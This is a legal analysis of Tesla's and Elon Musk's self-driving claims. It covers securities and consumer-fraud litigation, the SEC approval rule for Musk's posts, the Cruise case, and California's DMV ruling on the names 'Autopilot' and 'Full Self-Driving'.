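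Deleting the date, "by the end of next year," removes the deadline, but also the information a buyer would most like to have. A lawyer can sometimes correct a forecast instead of deleting it. In February 2019 Musk posted that Tesla "will make around 500k" cars that year. A few hours later he posted a correction that had gone through Tesla's approval process. He had meant that production would probably reach an annual rate of about 500,000 by the end of the year, and Tesla expected to deliver about 400,000 cars that year. The correction gave investors two useful forecasts in place of a misleading one. But Tesla could base those figures on its factories and order books. The imaginary automaker has no comparable basis for its date, so the lawyer deletes it.

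The company should also state the conditions its plan depends on. Regulatory approval is an obvious one, and a convenient one because it puts the likely cause of delay outside the company. But if the company's own technology isn't ready, an advertisement that mentions only regulators is another half-truth. The lawyer would add that the software may not work and that today's cars may not be able to run it.

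The lawyer also compares the advertisement with everything else the company publishes. If the owner's manual tells drivers to supervise at all times, the advertisement should not suggest otherwise. In its annual report for 2025, Tesla (2025) warned investors of "no guarantee" that changes to its cars' software or equipment "will perform as forecast in the timeframe we anticipate, or at all". Such warnings can help in court. The Ninth Circuit held that Tesla's repeated warnings of delay undermined the claim that it had acted with scienter. They are less useful against a car buyer, who has probably never read the annual report and may ask why the company wasn't as frank on its website.

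After all this, the sentence has become a paragraph:

> Every car we build today has eight cameras and a computer that we can update remotely. You must watch the road at all times. We are developing software intended to let the car drive itself. It may not work, regulators may not allow it, and it may need different hardware.

This wording is accurate but would fail as advertising. The marketing staff would reasonably ask why they should mention self-driving at all, and the lawyer would willingly cut the last two sentences. A review meant to produce a careful forecast can easily produce none, and people who want forecasts legally protected fear this outcome.

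Saying less is also much easier for a company that has not yet sold the feature. Tesla can stop advertising a future capability to new customers, but it can't stay silent with people who paid for Full Self-Driving years ago and want to know when, or whether, they will get it.

Even a perfect legal review achieves little if the chief executive then posts the original wording. A company can require executives to get approval before they post, but someone must be willing to enforce that rule against the chief executive.

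### The approval rule for Elon Musk's posts

The best-documented approval rule of this kind came from an SEC case unrelated to self-driving. In August 2018 Musk told more than 22 million Twitter followers that he could take Tesla private at $420 a share and that funding was secured. The SEC sued him the following month, alleging that he had not discussed specific terms with any potential funder. Musk settled two days later.

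In his settlement with the SEC, Musk agreed to pay $20 million, step down as chairman of Tesla's board for three years, and get approval before publishing anything in writing that could reasonably contain information material to Tesla or its shareholders. Judge Lewis Liman set out these terms in an April 2022 ruling, reproduced in Spiro's *Notice of Appeal* (2022). Tesla settled a related charge and had to set up the approval procedure (SEC, 2018).

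The arrangement broke down within months, when Musk published his first post about 500,000 cars without seeking approval and the SEC asked the court to hold him in contempt. Musk argued that the post was immaterial and merely "celebratory". Liman later wrote that this argument "bordered on the risible". *Elon's Tweets* (2019), a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, observed that the original settlement had not worked well. A rule that depends on what is "material" gives an executive room to decide that a post is immaterial and doesn't need approval.

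In April 2019 the SEC and Musk agreed to replace that test with a list of subjects. Musk must get approval from an experienced securities lawyer employed by Tesla before he writes about any of them. The list, which *Elon Musk Settles With SEC, Agrees To Limit Disclosures (Again)* (Niedermeyer, 2019) prints in full, includes the company's financial results, possible mergers, unpublished production figures and new "projection, forecast, or estimate numbers" about the business.

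Self-driving is not on the list. Musk would need approval for a new forecast of how many driverless taxis Tesla will operate, but probably not for a post that Teslas will soon drive themselves. A release date is arguably a forecast number, though the phrase more naturally refers to business figures. The rule also covers only written communications, so it would not have applied when Musk first made the Cross-Country Statement, speaking to reporters. A majority of Tesla's independent directors could add self-driving to the list if they believed this would protect shareholders.

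Musk evidently kept making forecasts about autonomy despite the rule. The investors who lost in the Ninth Circuit had sued over statements from 2019 to 2023, and Musk was subject to some version of the rule for that whole period.

Musk has tried and failed to escape the rule. In November 2021 he asked his Twitter followers whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla shares, and the SEC demanded documents showing whether a lawyer had approved the posts. Musk asked Liman to block parts of the demand and end the settlement. Liman refused, and the Second Circuit upheld that decision in *SEC v. Musk* (2023). The court found no evidence of harassment, since the SEC had opened only three inquiries into Musk's posts since 2018. It added that Musk could have fought the original case if he wanted to keep posting without oversight. It did not decide whether the rule would otherwise violate his right to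 free speech.

Musk's lawyers then petitioned the Supreme Court. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Burck, Michel and colleagues (2023) argued that the government should not be able to require someone to give up a constitutional right to settle a case. They wrote that the rule applied even to truthful posts, extended well beyond the subject of the 2018 case, and had no end date. They also noted that a jury in a separate investor lawsuit had found that the 2018 posts were not securities fraud.

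The complaint about truthful posts is serious, since people who must clear every forecast with a lawyer will probably publish fewer forecasts, both accurate and false. It is weaker coming from Elon Musk, who accepted the rule in a settlement. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 April 2024, without comment, according to Fortune's *Supreme Court rejects Elon Musk's attempt to free his X account* (2024).

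The approval rule for Tesla posts therefore appears to remain in force in December 2026. A more recent SEC case against Musk was separate from that rule and concerned the reporting of his stake in Twitter. Under the settlement described in the SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003*, a Musk trust would pay $1.5 million and the SEC would drop its claims against Musk personally. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge questioned the settlement's timing.

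### When a bold claim pays

Lawyers see the cost of a failed advertising claim more clearly than the sales it brings in. An executive has to weigh both, and a worked example with invented numbers shows how close the decision can be.

Suppose an automaker sells a $5,000 self-driving package to 60,000 customers. With modest wording it would have sold only 40,000, so the bold claim is responsible for 20,000 sales. If each extra copy of the software costs almost nothing, those sales add $100 million to the company's margin. Against this, the company faces three possible losses:

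| Possible loss | Chance | Cost if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds to buyers | 30% | $180 million | $54 million |
| Suspension of sales in one large state | 10% | $150 million | $15 million |
| Punitive damages after a crash | 5% | $200 million | $10 million |
| Total | | | $79 million |

The 30% chance of refunds combines a 60% chance that the software is seriously late with a 50% chance that buyers then win in court. The court values the features the company delivered at $2,000, so each buyer gets back $3,000. All 60,000 customers receive this refund, including the 40,000 who would have bought the package anyway, so the refunds can exceed the profit from the bold claim.

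On these numbers, the company still comes out $21 million ahead by making the claim, because the extra margin is $100 million and the expected cost is $79 million. A purely profit-seeking executive would therefore overrule the lawyer.

The answer reverses if the software is more likely to be late. Raising that chance from 60% to 90% increases the expected cost of refunds to $81 million and the total to $106 million, so the company would have done better to keep quiet. The tipping point is about 83%. An engineer who believes in the project might put the chance of a serious delay at 20%, which makes the bold claim look very profitable, while a lawyer who remembers how many automakers expected to sell self-driving cars by 2020 might put it at 90%. They could agree on everything else and still give opposite advice. Sincerely believing a forecast doesn't settle the matter, because a company that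 is too optimistic about its technology will also underestimate its legal risk.

Class actions matter even more. Without one, the expected cost of refunds falls almost to zero, leaving the company with an expected cost of about $25 million. It then makes a large net gain even if it is certain to miss its date.

Delay also makes the bold claim more attractive to the company. It collects the $5,000 immediately but may not have to pay for the claim until years later. LoSavio bought his packages in 2017 and was still in litigation in 2026. At a discount rate of 8% a year, $79 million due in eight years is equivalent to about $43 million today. The executive who approved the advertisement may also have left before the company has to pay.

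In the worst case, however, all three losses would occur and the company would owe $530 million, more than five times what it earned from the advertising claim. It might have to pay this from its own funds. Tesla, for example, tells investors that in most jurisdictions it generally self-insures against product liability claims over its vehicles. A large automaker could survive such a loss, but a start-up with $300 million in the bank could not, so its lawyer might reasonably advise silence even if making the advertising claim would be profitable on average.

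## When a forecast counts as a false statement

A company does not break the law merely by missing a forecast, because there was no fact for the forecast to contradict when the company made it. Judge Charles Breyer applied this rule in 2018 in *Wochos v. Tesla*, a suit by investors over Tesla's failure to build as many Model 3 cars as it had projected. He dismissed the complaint but allowed the investors to refile, writing that federal securities laws "do not punish companies for failing to achieve targets", according to the law firm Shearman.

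A forecast can mislead people about the present. An executive who announces that a car will drive itself next year gives the impression of believing it, so one who privately expects it to take ten years has already misled the audience. A forecast can also include a false statement of fact. "Our cars will drive themselves next year because they already have every sensor they need" is partly a claim about today's sensors, and an engineer may be able to disprove that part now.

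Promises have a separate rule, because a promise is about what the speaker will do. An automaker makes a promise when it tells owners it will send them new software, but it is predicting how well the engineering will go when it says the software will be able to drive across the country. California law treats a promise as deceit, called promissory fraud, if the speaker never intended to keep it. In *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), the California Supreme Court required more than a broken promise to prove that intent, such as evidence that the defendant never tried to perform or kept giving assurances after it was clear that it would not perform. Tesla has plainly tried to build self-driving software, so a buyer would struggle to show that it never meant to and would have a stronger argument based on its continued assurances.

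### Opinions under *Omnicare*

The Supreme Court set out the main test for when investors can sue over a statement of opinion in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought Omnicare's shares argued that its statement was false because the contracts were illegal, regardless of what the company believed.

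The Court rejected that argument, since a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be mistaken. It held that an opinion can still create liability if the speaker does not hold it or if it includes an untrue supporting fact. An opinion can also mislead by omission. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful implies that it has looked into the question, so investors may have a claim if the company never asked a lawyer or if its lawyers advised the opposite. But the company need not mention every doubt, and the Court gave the example of a single junior lawyer disagreeing with several senior colleagues.

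In a self-driving case, the test would protect a release date that most of the engineering managers endorsed, even if one of them thought it absurd, but probably not a date that the chief executive invented without asking them. Investors face a difficulty because they must identify particular facts about how the company reached its opinion, usually before seeing any of its documents.

Wording can make a claim look more like an opinion. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, discuss a case against the software company GitLab, which often began statements about its AI products with phrases such as "we believe". A federal judge dismissed the case partly because this phrasing signalled optimism rather than verifiable fact. Pao and colleagues call such qualifiers "an effective defensive tool". Under *Omnicare*, however, these phrases don't protect a speaker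 who doesn't hold the belief, and an automaker can't make a factual claim, such as the number of cameras on a car, into an opinion by adding "we believe".

### The safe harbour for forecasts

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act (PSLRA), the 1995 law that partly protects companies from investors' suits, contains a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements. A company can use it in any of three ways:

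- It labels the statement as forward-looking and accompanies it with "meaningful cautionary" language, which must identify important factors that could make the result differ from the forecast.
- The statement is immaterial.
- The investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

Because the statute joins these conditions with "or", a company needs to meet only one. The Ninth Circuit concluded in *In re Cutera* (2010) that the speaker's state of mind is irrelevant if the cautionary language is good enough. A chief executive could therefore knowingly publish a false forecast and still escape an investor's suit. The main safeguard against this is the requirement that the cautionary language be "meaningful". A general remark that the future is uncertain is not enough, and courts have rejected warnings that a risk might arise when it already had. For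 example, "our sensors may prove inadequate" would be a poor warning if the company's tests had already shown that they were.

If a forecast has no adequate warning, the safe harbour still requires investors to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. This is stricter than the ordinary scienter requirement, because recklessness is not enough. For spoken forecasts, the speaker can refer listeners to a written document that lists the risks. Social media posts often have no such warning. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025), a law-firm newsletter that also covers Tesla, cautions companies that courts may examine these posts as closely as formal filings.

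The safe harbour doesn't protect claims about the present, even in a sentence that also contains a forecast. The two can be hard to separate. In *Wochos* (2021), the Ninth Circuit treated Tesla's claim to be "on track" for a production target as part of the forecast, because anyone who announces a target implies that it is still achievable. The Hardware Statement is different because it described what was already in the car.

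### Claims about the present at GM's Cruise

Cruise, the robotaxi company that GM controlled, made several claims to investors about what its cars could already do. In October 2021 its chief executive, Dan Ammann, said Cruise had a system that "can operate without a human in the loop now". In March 2022 his successor, Kyle Vogt, said there was "basically zero incremental work to get to revenue". In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's permits, and investors sued GM and Cruise, alleging that the cars had needed frequent help from remote staff.

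Judge Shalina Kumar ruled on the investors' claims in March 2025 (FindLaw, *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*). Most of the claims over the phrase "fully driverless" failed because GM's executives had repeatedly explained that it meant there was no safety driver in the car, which was true, and Cruise had disclosed its use of remote operators. Kumar allowed the claim over Ammann's remark about "the loop" because a reasonable investor could take it to mean that no human was helping from anywhere. She also let investors pursue Cruise, Vogt and another Cruise executive over statements that the cars had reached "Level 4".

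Pao and colleagues conclude from this ruling that technical language is riskier than plain English, because a judge who cannot evaluate a technical claim will hesitate to dismiss a challenge to it. That may explain the ruling on "Level 4", but "without a human in the loop" is also fairly plain English, and Kumar did not accept the argument that it was true. The executives' explanation of what they meant by "driverless" seems to be what helped GM.

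Kumar later dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers because they had not made the surviving statements about Cruise's readiness for business, GM's lawyers reported in Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026). Cruise was still contesting the case in September 2026, when it argued that the lead investors lacked standing to sue, according to Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*.

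### What Tesla's buyers were allowed to pursue

Thomas LoSavio, a retired lawyer, hoped a self-driving car would keep him safer if his reflexes deteriorated with age, Jonathan Stempel reported for Reuters in 2024. His case rests on the Hardware Statement and the Cross-Country Statement, which Tesla and Musk published differently.

Musk made the Hardware Statement at the October 2016 press conference, saying that every car leaving the factory had the "hardware necessary for Level 5 Autonomy", the highest level on the SAE scale. Tesla published versions of it in a blog post that month and in a newsletter in November. It also kept a version on its website's Autopilot page from October 2016 until August 2024, and at times on the Model S and Model X pages. In May 2017, Musk told investors on an earnings call that Tesla's cars had the sensors and computing power for "at least level 4 to level 5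 autonomy", according to Migliaccio & Rathod's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), later filed by another Tesla owner.

Musk made the Cross-Country Statement himself, once at the press conference and in different versions in three Twitter posts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that it was ever on Tesla's website. In the first post, in January 2016, Musk predicted that within two years an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York. In May 2017 he wrote that the coast-to-coast demonstration was still on for the end of the year and "just software limited". Two years later he wrote that Tesla "could have gamed" the trip the year before, but that once it made the drive, every owner with Full Self-Driving would be able to do the same.

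These were forecasts, but "just software limited" was also a claim about the present, that the hardware in owners' cars was not the obstacle. A buyer who can show that Tesla knew otherwise in May 2017 does not need to prove anything about Musk's optimism.

Judge Rita Lin considered Tesla's motion to dismiss the case in May 2024. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. According to Claims Journal, Lin wrote that if Tesla had meant its hardware was sufficient for high or full automation, the complaint "plainly alleges sufficient falsity". Because this conclusion was conditional, Tesla could still argue later that it had meant something else, although Musk's reference to Level 5 makes a narrower meaning hard to find.

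Lin let LoSavio pursue claims for fraud, negligence and negligent misrepresentation, and related claims under California's consumer statutes, but only if they were based on one of the two statements. She rejected a claim based on Tesla's video because the car in it really was driving itself, even if it allegedly did so badly, and the video contained no promise of full autonomy by any date.

She also discussed how Musk's forecasts had changed. *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Makes Headway in Court*, an article on the website CarComplaints, quotes her as writing that Tesla had allegedly lied about its progress "incrementally and with increasing specificity over time", with full automation always a year away. This probably helped LoSavio explain why he waited until September 2022 to sue over a purchase he made in early 2017, since a buyer who hears every year that the feature is nearly ready has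 a reason to keep waiting.

Daily Journal's *Tesla must face lawsuit over self-driving technology, judge rules* (2024) reported that Lin dismissed both the express and the implied warranty claims, but not why. Those claims faced two obstacles unrelated to whether the Hardware Statement was true. LoSavio had owned the car for more than five years, which is past the usual four-year limit for such claims. Tesla had also argued that the buyers did not notify it before suing, as warranty law generally requires.

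### Musk's admission about Hardware 3

Tesla numbers the computers and sensors in its cars, and Hardware 3 was the version before the current Hardware 4. On an earnings call in January 2025, someone asked Musk whether Tesla would have to upgrade cars with Hardware 3. "I think the honest answer is that we're going to have to" do so for people who had bought Full Self-Driving, he replied, adding that it would be "painful and difficult". (Court papers sometimes date this admission to 2024 because the call covered the last quarter of that year.)

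In April 2026, Musk said that "Hardware 3 simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD," according to Migliaccio & Rathod. This was blunter than his January 2025 answer, which could still be read as a plan to improve the cars. He said owners would need new cameras as well as a new computer, and Tesla would have to set up small factories in major cities to do the work efficiently. The complaint, filed in June 2026 for a Kentucky man who had paid $7,000 for Full Self-Driving in 2020, alleges that Tesla had not begun these upgrades.

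The admission is strong evidence that the Hardware Statement was false for cars with Hardware 3, and therefore almost certainly for cars with older, weaker equipment, because it comes from Tesla's chief executive and addresses the same subject as the statement. A buyer whose claim requires only a misleading statement may need little more evidence that it was false, but a fraud claim still needs evidence of what Tesla knew at the time of the purchase.

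### What Tesla's investors failed to show

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, in the same federal district as Lin, dismissed the investors' suit in September 2024, four months after Lin had let LoSavio's continue. The two complaints overlapped. Lin had mentioned Musk's April 2017 forecast that drivers would be able to sleep in a moving Tesla within about two years. The investors complained of Musk's assurances that drivers could "go to sleep" in their cars by 2020, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk's Autopilot Marketing* (2024).

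Martínez-Olguín applied the safe harbour to Musk's timelines and his expectations about future safety. As Goodwin explains, she found either that Tesla had given adequate warnings or that the investors had not shown that Musk knew the forecasts were false. She treated "absurdly safe" and "superhuman" as puffery, but not Musk's claim that safety "bears out in the statistics", which someone could check. The investors also lost on that claim because their evidence of crashes and technical faults did not contradict it.

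The investors also argued that Tesla could not use the safe harbour for forecasts at all. A company loses that protection for three years after an order that bars it from violating anti-fraud rules, and Tesla had settled with the SEC over Musk's 2018 post about taking the company private. But the SEC had accused Musk of fraud and Tesla only of poor disclosure controls. Judge Martínez-Olguín held that the rule on disclosure controls was not an anti-fraud rule, so Tesla could still use the safe harbour.

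The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 2 December 2025. It did not decide the question about the SEC settlement, because it found that the investors had failed to allege either falsity or scienter. The court sorted Musk's statements into three groups.

The investors read the safety statements as a claim that Tesla's software drove more safely than humans. The judges thought Musk had claimed only that a driver with the software was safer than one without it, since Tesla told people that the system needed "a fully attentive driver". On this reading, evidence that drivers often had to intervene did not make the statements false. (Buyers have more to work with, because the safety comparison in the Hardware Statement made no mention of an attentive human.)

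The capability statements included Musk's claim that the system was "capable of zero intervention drives". The judges did not take this to mean that Tesla had achieved full autonomy, partly because Musk had also said that he still had to intervene. That distinction is fair, since a system can complete some drives without intervention and still need it on others. But a company can still imply reliable performance with a sentence that is literally true of its best results.

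Eight of the statements forecast when Tesla would reach full autonomy. The judges classed at least four of them as opinions and, applying *Omnicare*, found that the investors had not alleged facts showing that Musk did not honestly believe the dates. In a single sentence, the judges also found that the investors had not met the tests for the other ways an opinion can mislead. They held that the investors had not shown that the remaining forecasts were false when Musk made them.

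Tesla's letters to the California DMV were the investors' most interesting evidence, because they described the company's progress to a regulator that could check it. But the letters came too late to disprove Musk's earlier forecasts. They also carried little weight on scienter, since they concerned only the city-street steering feature and Tesla had been "equivocal" about whether it could reach full autonomy by the end of the year. That equivocation could support the investors' side too. If Tesla was unsure in private while Musk was confident in public, an investor might reasonably have wanted to know. But uncertainty within the company falls far short of showing that it knew Musk was wrong.

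To show scienter, the investors had to allege facts that made deliberate recklessness or an intent to deceive at least as likely as any innocent explanation. They pointed out that Musk was closely involved in the engineering, but the judges said the investors had not identified anything he learned there that contradicted his statements. His share sales didn't help their case either, because he sold after the bad news had come out and needed cash to buy Twitter.

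The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts. But it is the only federal appeals ruling on whether Musk's self-driving forecasts amounted to securities fraud, and Tesla already cites it to defend itself in other cases.

### Why the two cases came out differently

| Element | Buyers (order of May 2024) | Investors (appeal ruling of December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | The Hardware Statement and the Cross-Country Statement, first made in 2016 | Statements about safety, capability and timing, made from 2019 to 2023 |
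| Falsity | Adequately alleged for both statements | Not adequately alleged for any group |
| State of mind | Little or none needed under the consumer statutes; knowledge or recklessness needed for fraud | Facts giving a "strong inference" of intent or deliberate recklessness |
| Special protection for forecasts | None | *Omnicare* for opinions; the trial judge also applied the safe harbour |
| Reliance and loss | LoSavio plausibly alleged that he relied on the statements | Tesla's argument about the cause of the losses left undecided |
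| Result | Claims based on the two statements continued; warranty claims failed | The whole suit failed |

Neither court held a trial, so neither decided whether Tesla lied. Lin ruled that LoSavio might be able to prove it did, while the Ninth Circuit ruled that the investors had not alleged enough for their case to proceed. LoSavio's own case is still pending, but the appeals court has since ruled that he cannot represent other buyers as a class.

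The results differed partly because the cases faced different pleading rules. Both sets of plaintiffs accused Tesla of fraud, but ordinary federal procedure lets a plaintiff allege knowledge in general terms, as long as the complaint details the false statement itself. The PSLRA also requires investors to give detailed facts about the speaker's state of mind, usually without access to the company's documents. LoSavio got access to documents after a ruling that the investors never obtained.

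Who is suing matters a great deal for pure forecasts, but less for claims about existing hardware. If investors had sued over the Hardware Statement, the safe harbour would not have covered it, because it was a claim about existing equipment. They would probably have had a much stronger case that the statement was false, but would still have needed evidence that Musk knew the hardware was inadequate or was deliberately reckless about it. If LoSavio had sued over Musk's later timelines, he might well have got past a motion to dismiss, since Lin accepted the Cross-Country Statement, which is also a dated forecast.

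### The robotaxi suit and the criminal inquiry

Denise Morand, a Tesla shareholder, brought another proposed class action in Texas in August 2025. It covers people who bought shares between April 2023 and 22 June 2025, the day Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin. She alleges that Tesla, Musk and two finance chiefs concealed a "significant risk" in the company's self-driving technology, CFO Dive reported. Tesla asked the court to dismiss the suit in April 2026, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" in California and at the Ninth Circuit (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*). The motion still appeared undecided in early December 2026.

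Tesla's comparison is only partly persuasive. A Texas court need not follow the Ninth Circuit, and Tesla was by then close to running its cars as taxis, so it presumably had much more test data than in 2019. If those data contradicted what it told investors, Morand would have the kind of evidence the California investors lacked. But she also has to meet the PSLRA's pleading requirements before she can demand the data.

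In May 2024 Stempel reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that federal prosecutors were also examining whether Tesla had committed securities or wire fraud by misleading investors about self-driving. There has been no public sign of charges since, and it is unclear whether the inquiry is still open. Prosecutors can obtain a company's documents before they accuse it of anything, so they don't have the investors' main handicap. But they would have to prove intent to defraud beyond reasonable doubt, so a decision not to charge Tesla would not show that its forecasts were honest.

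### What would show whether a forecast was honest

A missed date is weak evidence that a forecast was a lie. As a hypothetical example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular self-driving forecast is a lie, and that honest forecasts of this kind fail 80% of the time while dishonest ones always fail. When the date passes without a self-driving car, the chance of a lie rises only to about 24%. Suppose an email then turns up in which the head of engineering told the chief executive, a week before the forecast, that the date was impossible. If such emails exist in 60% of dishonest cases and 5% of honest ones, the chance rises from 24% to about 79%.

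Further missed dates add limited evidence that a company disbelieved its forecasts, because a company that was sincerely too optimistic would miss them too. They do make it harder for the company to argue that it still had reasonable grounds for its next forecast. This matters for a consumer claim based on what the company should have known, but much less for a securities claim.

For the Cross-Country Statement, the best evidence would be Tesla's records from before each of Musk's posts. They might show whether anyone was preparing the drive, how often test drivers had to take over, and what Musk heard about it. A schedule that the engineers had approved would be evidence that he was honest, even though the drive never happened. His 2019 remark that Tesla "could have gamed" the trip could mean either that Tesla had a good prototype and refused to fake a demonstration, or that the software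 could manage the route only with special preparation.

LoSavio also has evidence that Tesla never applied for approval to deploy a Level 3 or higher car in California. A company that expected to release such a car within a year would probably have begun the process. But Tesla might have been waiting until the software was ready, which is consistent with forecasts that were honest but repeatedly wrong.

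The Hardware Statement may have been honest when Tesla published it in 2016 but become dishonest during the almost eight years it stayed on the company's website. Tesla removed it in August 2024, five months before Musk conceded that Hardware 3 would need replacing. Engineers' estimates of the computing power and camera quality needed for full autonomy would show when the company first had serious doubts. If those doubts reached Musk only in mid-2024, Tesla acted fairly promptly, at least towards new customers, but if they reached him in 2021, Tesla spent the next three years selling Full Self-Driving with a claim it had reason to think was false.

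## Whether a disclaimer cures a misleading name

A court can judge Tesla's product names without reading its engineers' emails, because the dispute is about what the company published. In June 2022 Tesla offered a package called "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website and stated there that the features then available "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The warning was accurate, but whether it was enough depends on how the law treats an advertisement whose small print contradicts the product's name.

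### Headlines and fine print

Under its net impression test, the FTC looks at the whole advertisement, including the product's name, the pictures and the small print, and asks what message a reasonable buyer would take from it. In its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the agency warned that accurate text may not remedy a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. It added that a seller can break the law by using a deceptive claim to make first contact with a buyer, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

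The Federal Trade Commission's guide to online advertising, *.com Disclosures* (2013), explains that a disclosure can limit a claim but cannot contradict it. An electric-car maker that advertises a range of 300 miles can add "in mild weather at 65 mph", which tells buyers when the claim holds, but not "actual range 150 miles", which contradicts it.

The Ninth Circuit took the same approach in *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006). The defendants had mailed small cheques, usually for $3.50, to businesses and individuals. Under fine print on the back, anyone who cashed a cheque signed up for internet service at a monthly fee. About 225,000 recipients cashed them, and fewer than 1% of those ever logged on. The court held that the mailing was deceptive even though it disclosed the terms.

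Courts are slightly more lenient about names, because a company may have spent years building a name's reputation. In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), the FTC had banned the name "Alpacuna" for a coat because it led some buyers to expect vicuña, a rare and expensive wool. The Supreme Court sent the case back and told the agency to consider whether a few explanatory words would prevent the deception. But in 1937 a federal appeals court had refused to let the Army and Navy Trading Company keep its name with an explanation. The company sold mostly ordinary goods rather than military ones, so an honest explanation would have contradicted the name.

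"Full Self-Driving" has the same difficulty as "Army and Navy". "Autopilot" is more like "Alpacuna", since it suggests something without quite stating it.

### California's case against Tesla

The California DMV opened an investigation in May 2021. In July 2022 it filed two accusations, one against Tesla's licence to make cars and one against its licence to sell them. California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) in the dealer case lists four kinds of wording, which Tesla had advertised on at least five dates between May 2021 and July 2022:

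- the name "Autopilot";
- the name "Full Self-Driving Capability";
- the sentence about "short and long-distance trips" with no action by the person in the driver's seat;
- a passage about an owner who gets in and names a destination, or says nothing and lets the car check the calendar, then steps out at the entrance while the car goes off to park itself.

The DMV accused Tesla of breaking a section of the state's Vehicle Code on untrue or misleading advertising, and a regulation that requires car advertisements to have a factual basis. The section covers statements that a dealer should have known were misleading, so the DMV didn't have to prove that Tesla meant to deceive anyone. (The advertisements predate California's separate ban on certain names for driver assistance.)

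In its press releases, the DMV dates the accusations to November 2023, but that is when it filed an amended version, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*. The case was more than a year old when Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name.

Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge, refused to dismiss the case in June 2024, heard the evidence in July 2025 and sent the DMV a proposed decision on 20 November. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes its main findings. Cox called the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". She did not think that "Autopilot" was "unambiguously false", but she placed it in "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead buyers while keeping some deniability. She found that a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot did not need the driver's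 constant attention.

Cox proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian", but she saw no reason to expect the company to change its advertising without such a threat. She refused to order restitution because the case had not established a measurable financial loss and working out each buyer's share would have been impractical.

On 16 December 2025 the California DMV adopted Cox's findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence, which protected Tesla's factory in Fremont, and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Some news reports put the period at 90 days. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reported that Steve Gordon, the DMV's director, said the agency was giving Tesla "one more chance".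 Tesla had registered more than 135,000 new cars in California in the first nine months of 2025, so a 30-day suspension might have delayed or prevented about 15,000 sales.

Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. On 17 February 2026 the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend either licence.

Cox was harsher about "Full Self-Driving", yet Tesla kept those words and gave up "Autopilot". The DMV accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" because the bracket makes clear that a driver must supervise. In 2022, however, it had argued that Tesla's disclaimer "contradicts" the names and "does not cure the violation", and "(Supervised)" arguably contradicts "Full" in the same way. The main difference is where the warning appears. Anyone who reads the new name also reads the bracket, whereas a buyer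 could easily miss a sentence further down the page. That distinction is sensible, but on a strict reading of the FTC's guidance, no qualifier could cure a name that is simply false.

### "Capability" as a word about the future

At the June 2024 hearing, Tesla's lawyers argued that "capability" in the name described what the cars would be able to do after software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Tesla also argued that the two longer passages appeared only on an "aspirational" page for recruiting engineers, which no longer exists, according to The Star's *Has Musk lied about self-driving Teslas?* (2025).

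"Capability" normally refers to what a thing can already do. The argument that it means future potential has some basis in ordinary English. A house with "loft conversion potential" doesn't have a converted loft, and people who paid for Full Self-Driving in 2016 mostly knew they were paying for something to come. But Cox rejected the same argument about the "short and long-distance trips" sentence because Tesla had written it in the present tense. The recruitment page was on a public website, where customers could read it too.

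Tesla's reading also creates a problem for the company. If the name meant that today's car would drive itself after an update, it was wrong about cars with Hardware 3, because Musk has since conceded that their hardware would need upgrading.

Tesla also argued that "no reasonable person" would take "Full Self-Driving" to mean that the car fully drives itself, according to Electrek. That is hard to reconcile with the argument about "capability", because the name can hardly be a sincere forecast of full self-driving if no sensible buyer would think it refers to that.

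Norway's consumer authority, Forbrukertilsynet, told Tesla in *Marketing and terms for driver assistance* (2021) that marketing a product still under development as if it were complete can mislead. A seller can avoid this by giving the future product its own name and saying plainly that it does not exist yet.

### The warnings

Tesla relied most heavily on its warnings. Its lawyers told Cox that it had "clearly and consistently" explained that drivers must supervise. In its later court challenge, Tesla argued that nobody could buy or use the features without encountering these warnings, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

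A warning beside the order button is a good defense against a buyer who read it and then sues. But the net impression test also covers reasonable people who read quickly.

The wording of the warning matters too. Tesla's disclaimer covered the "currently enabled" features, which suggests that later ones might make the car autonomous, so the disclaimer also did a little to advertise future capability.

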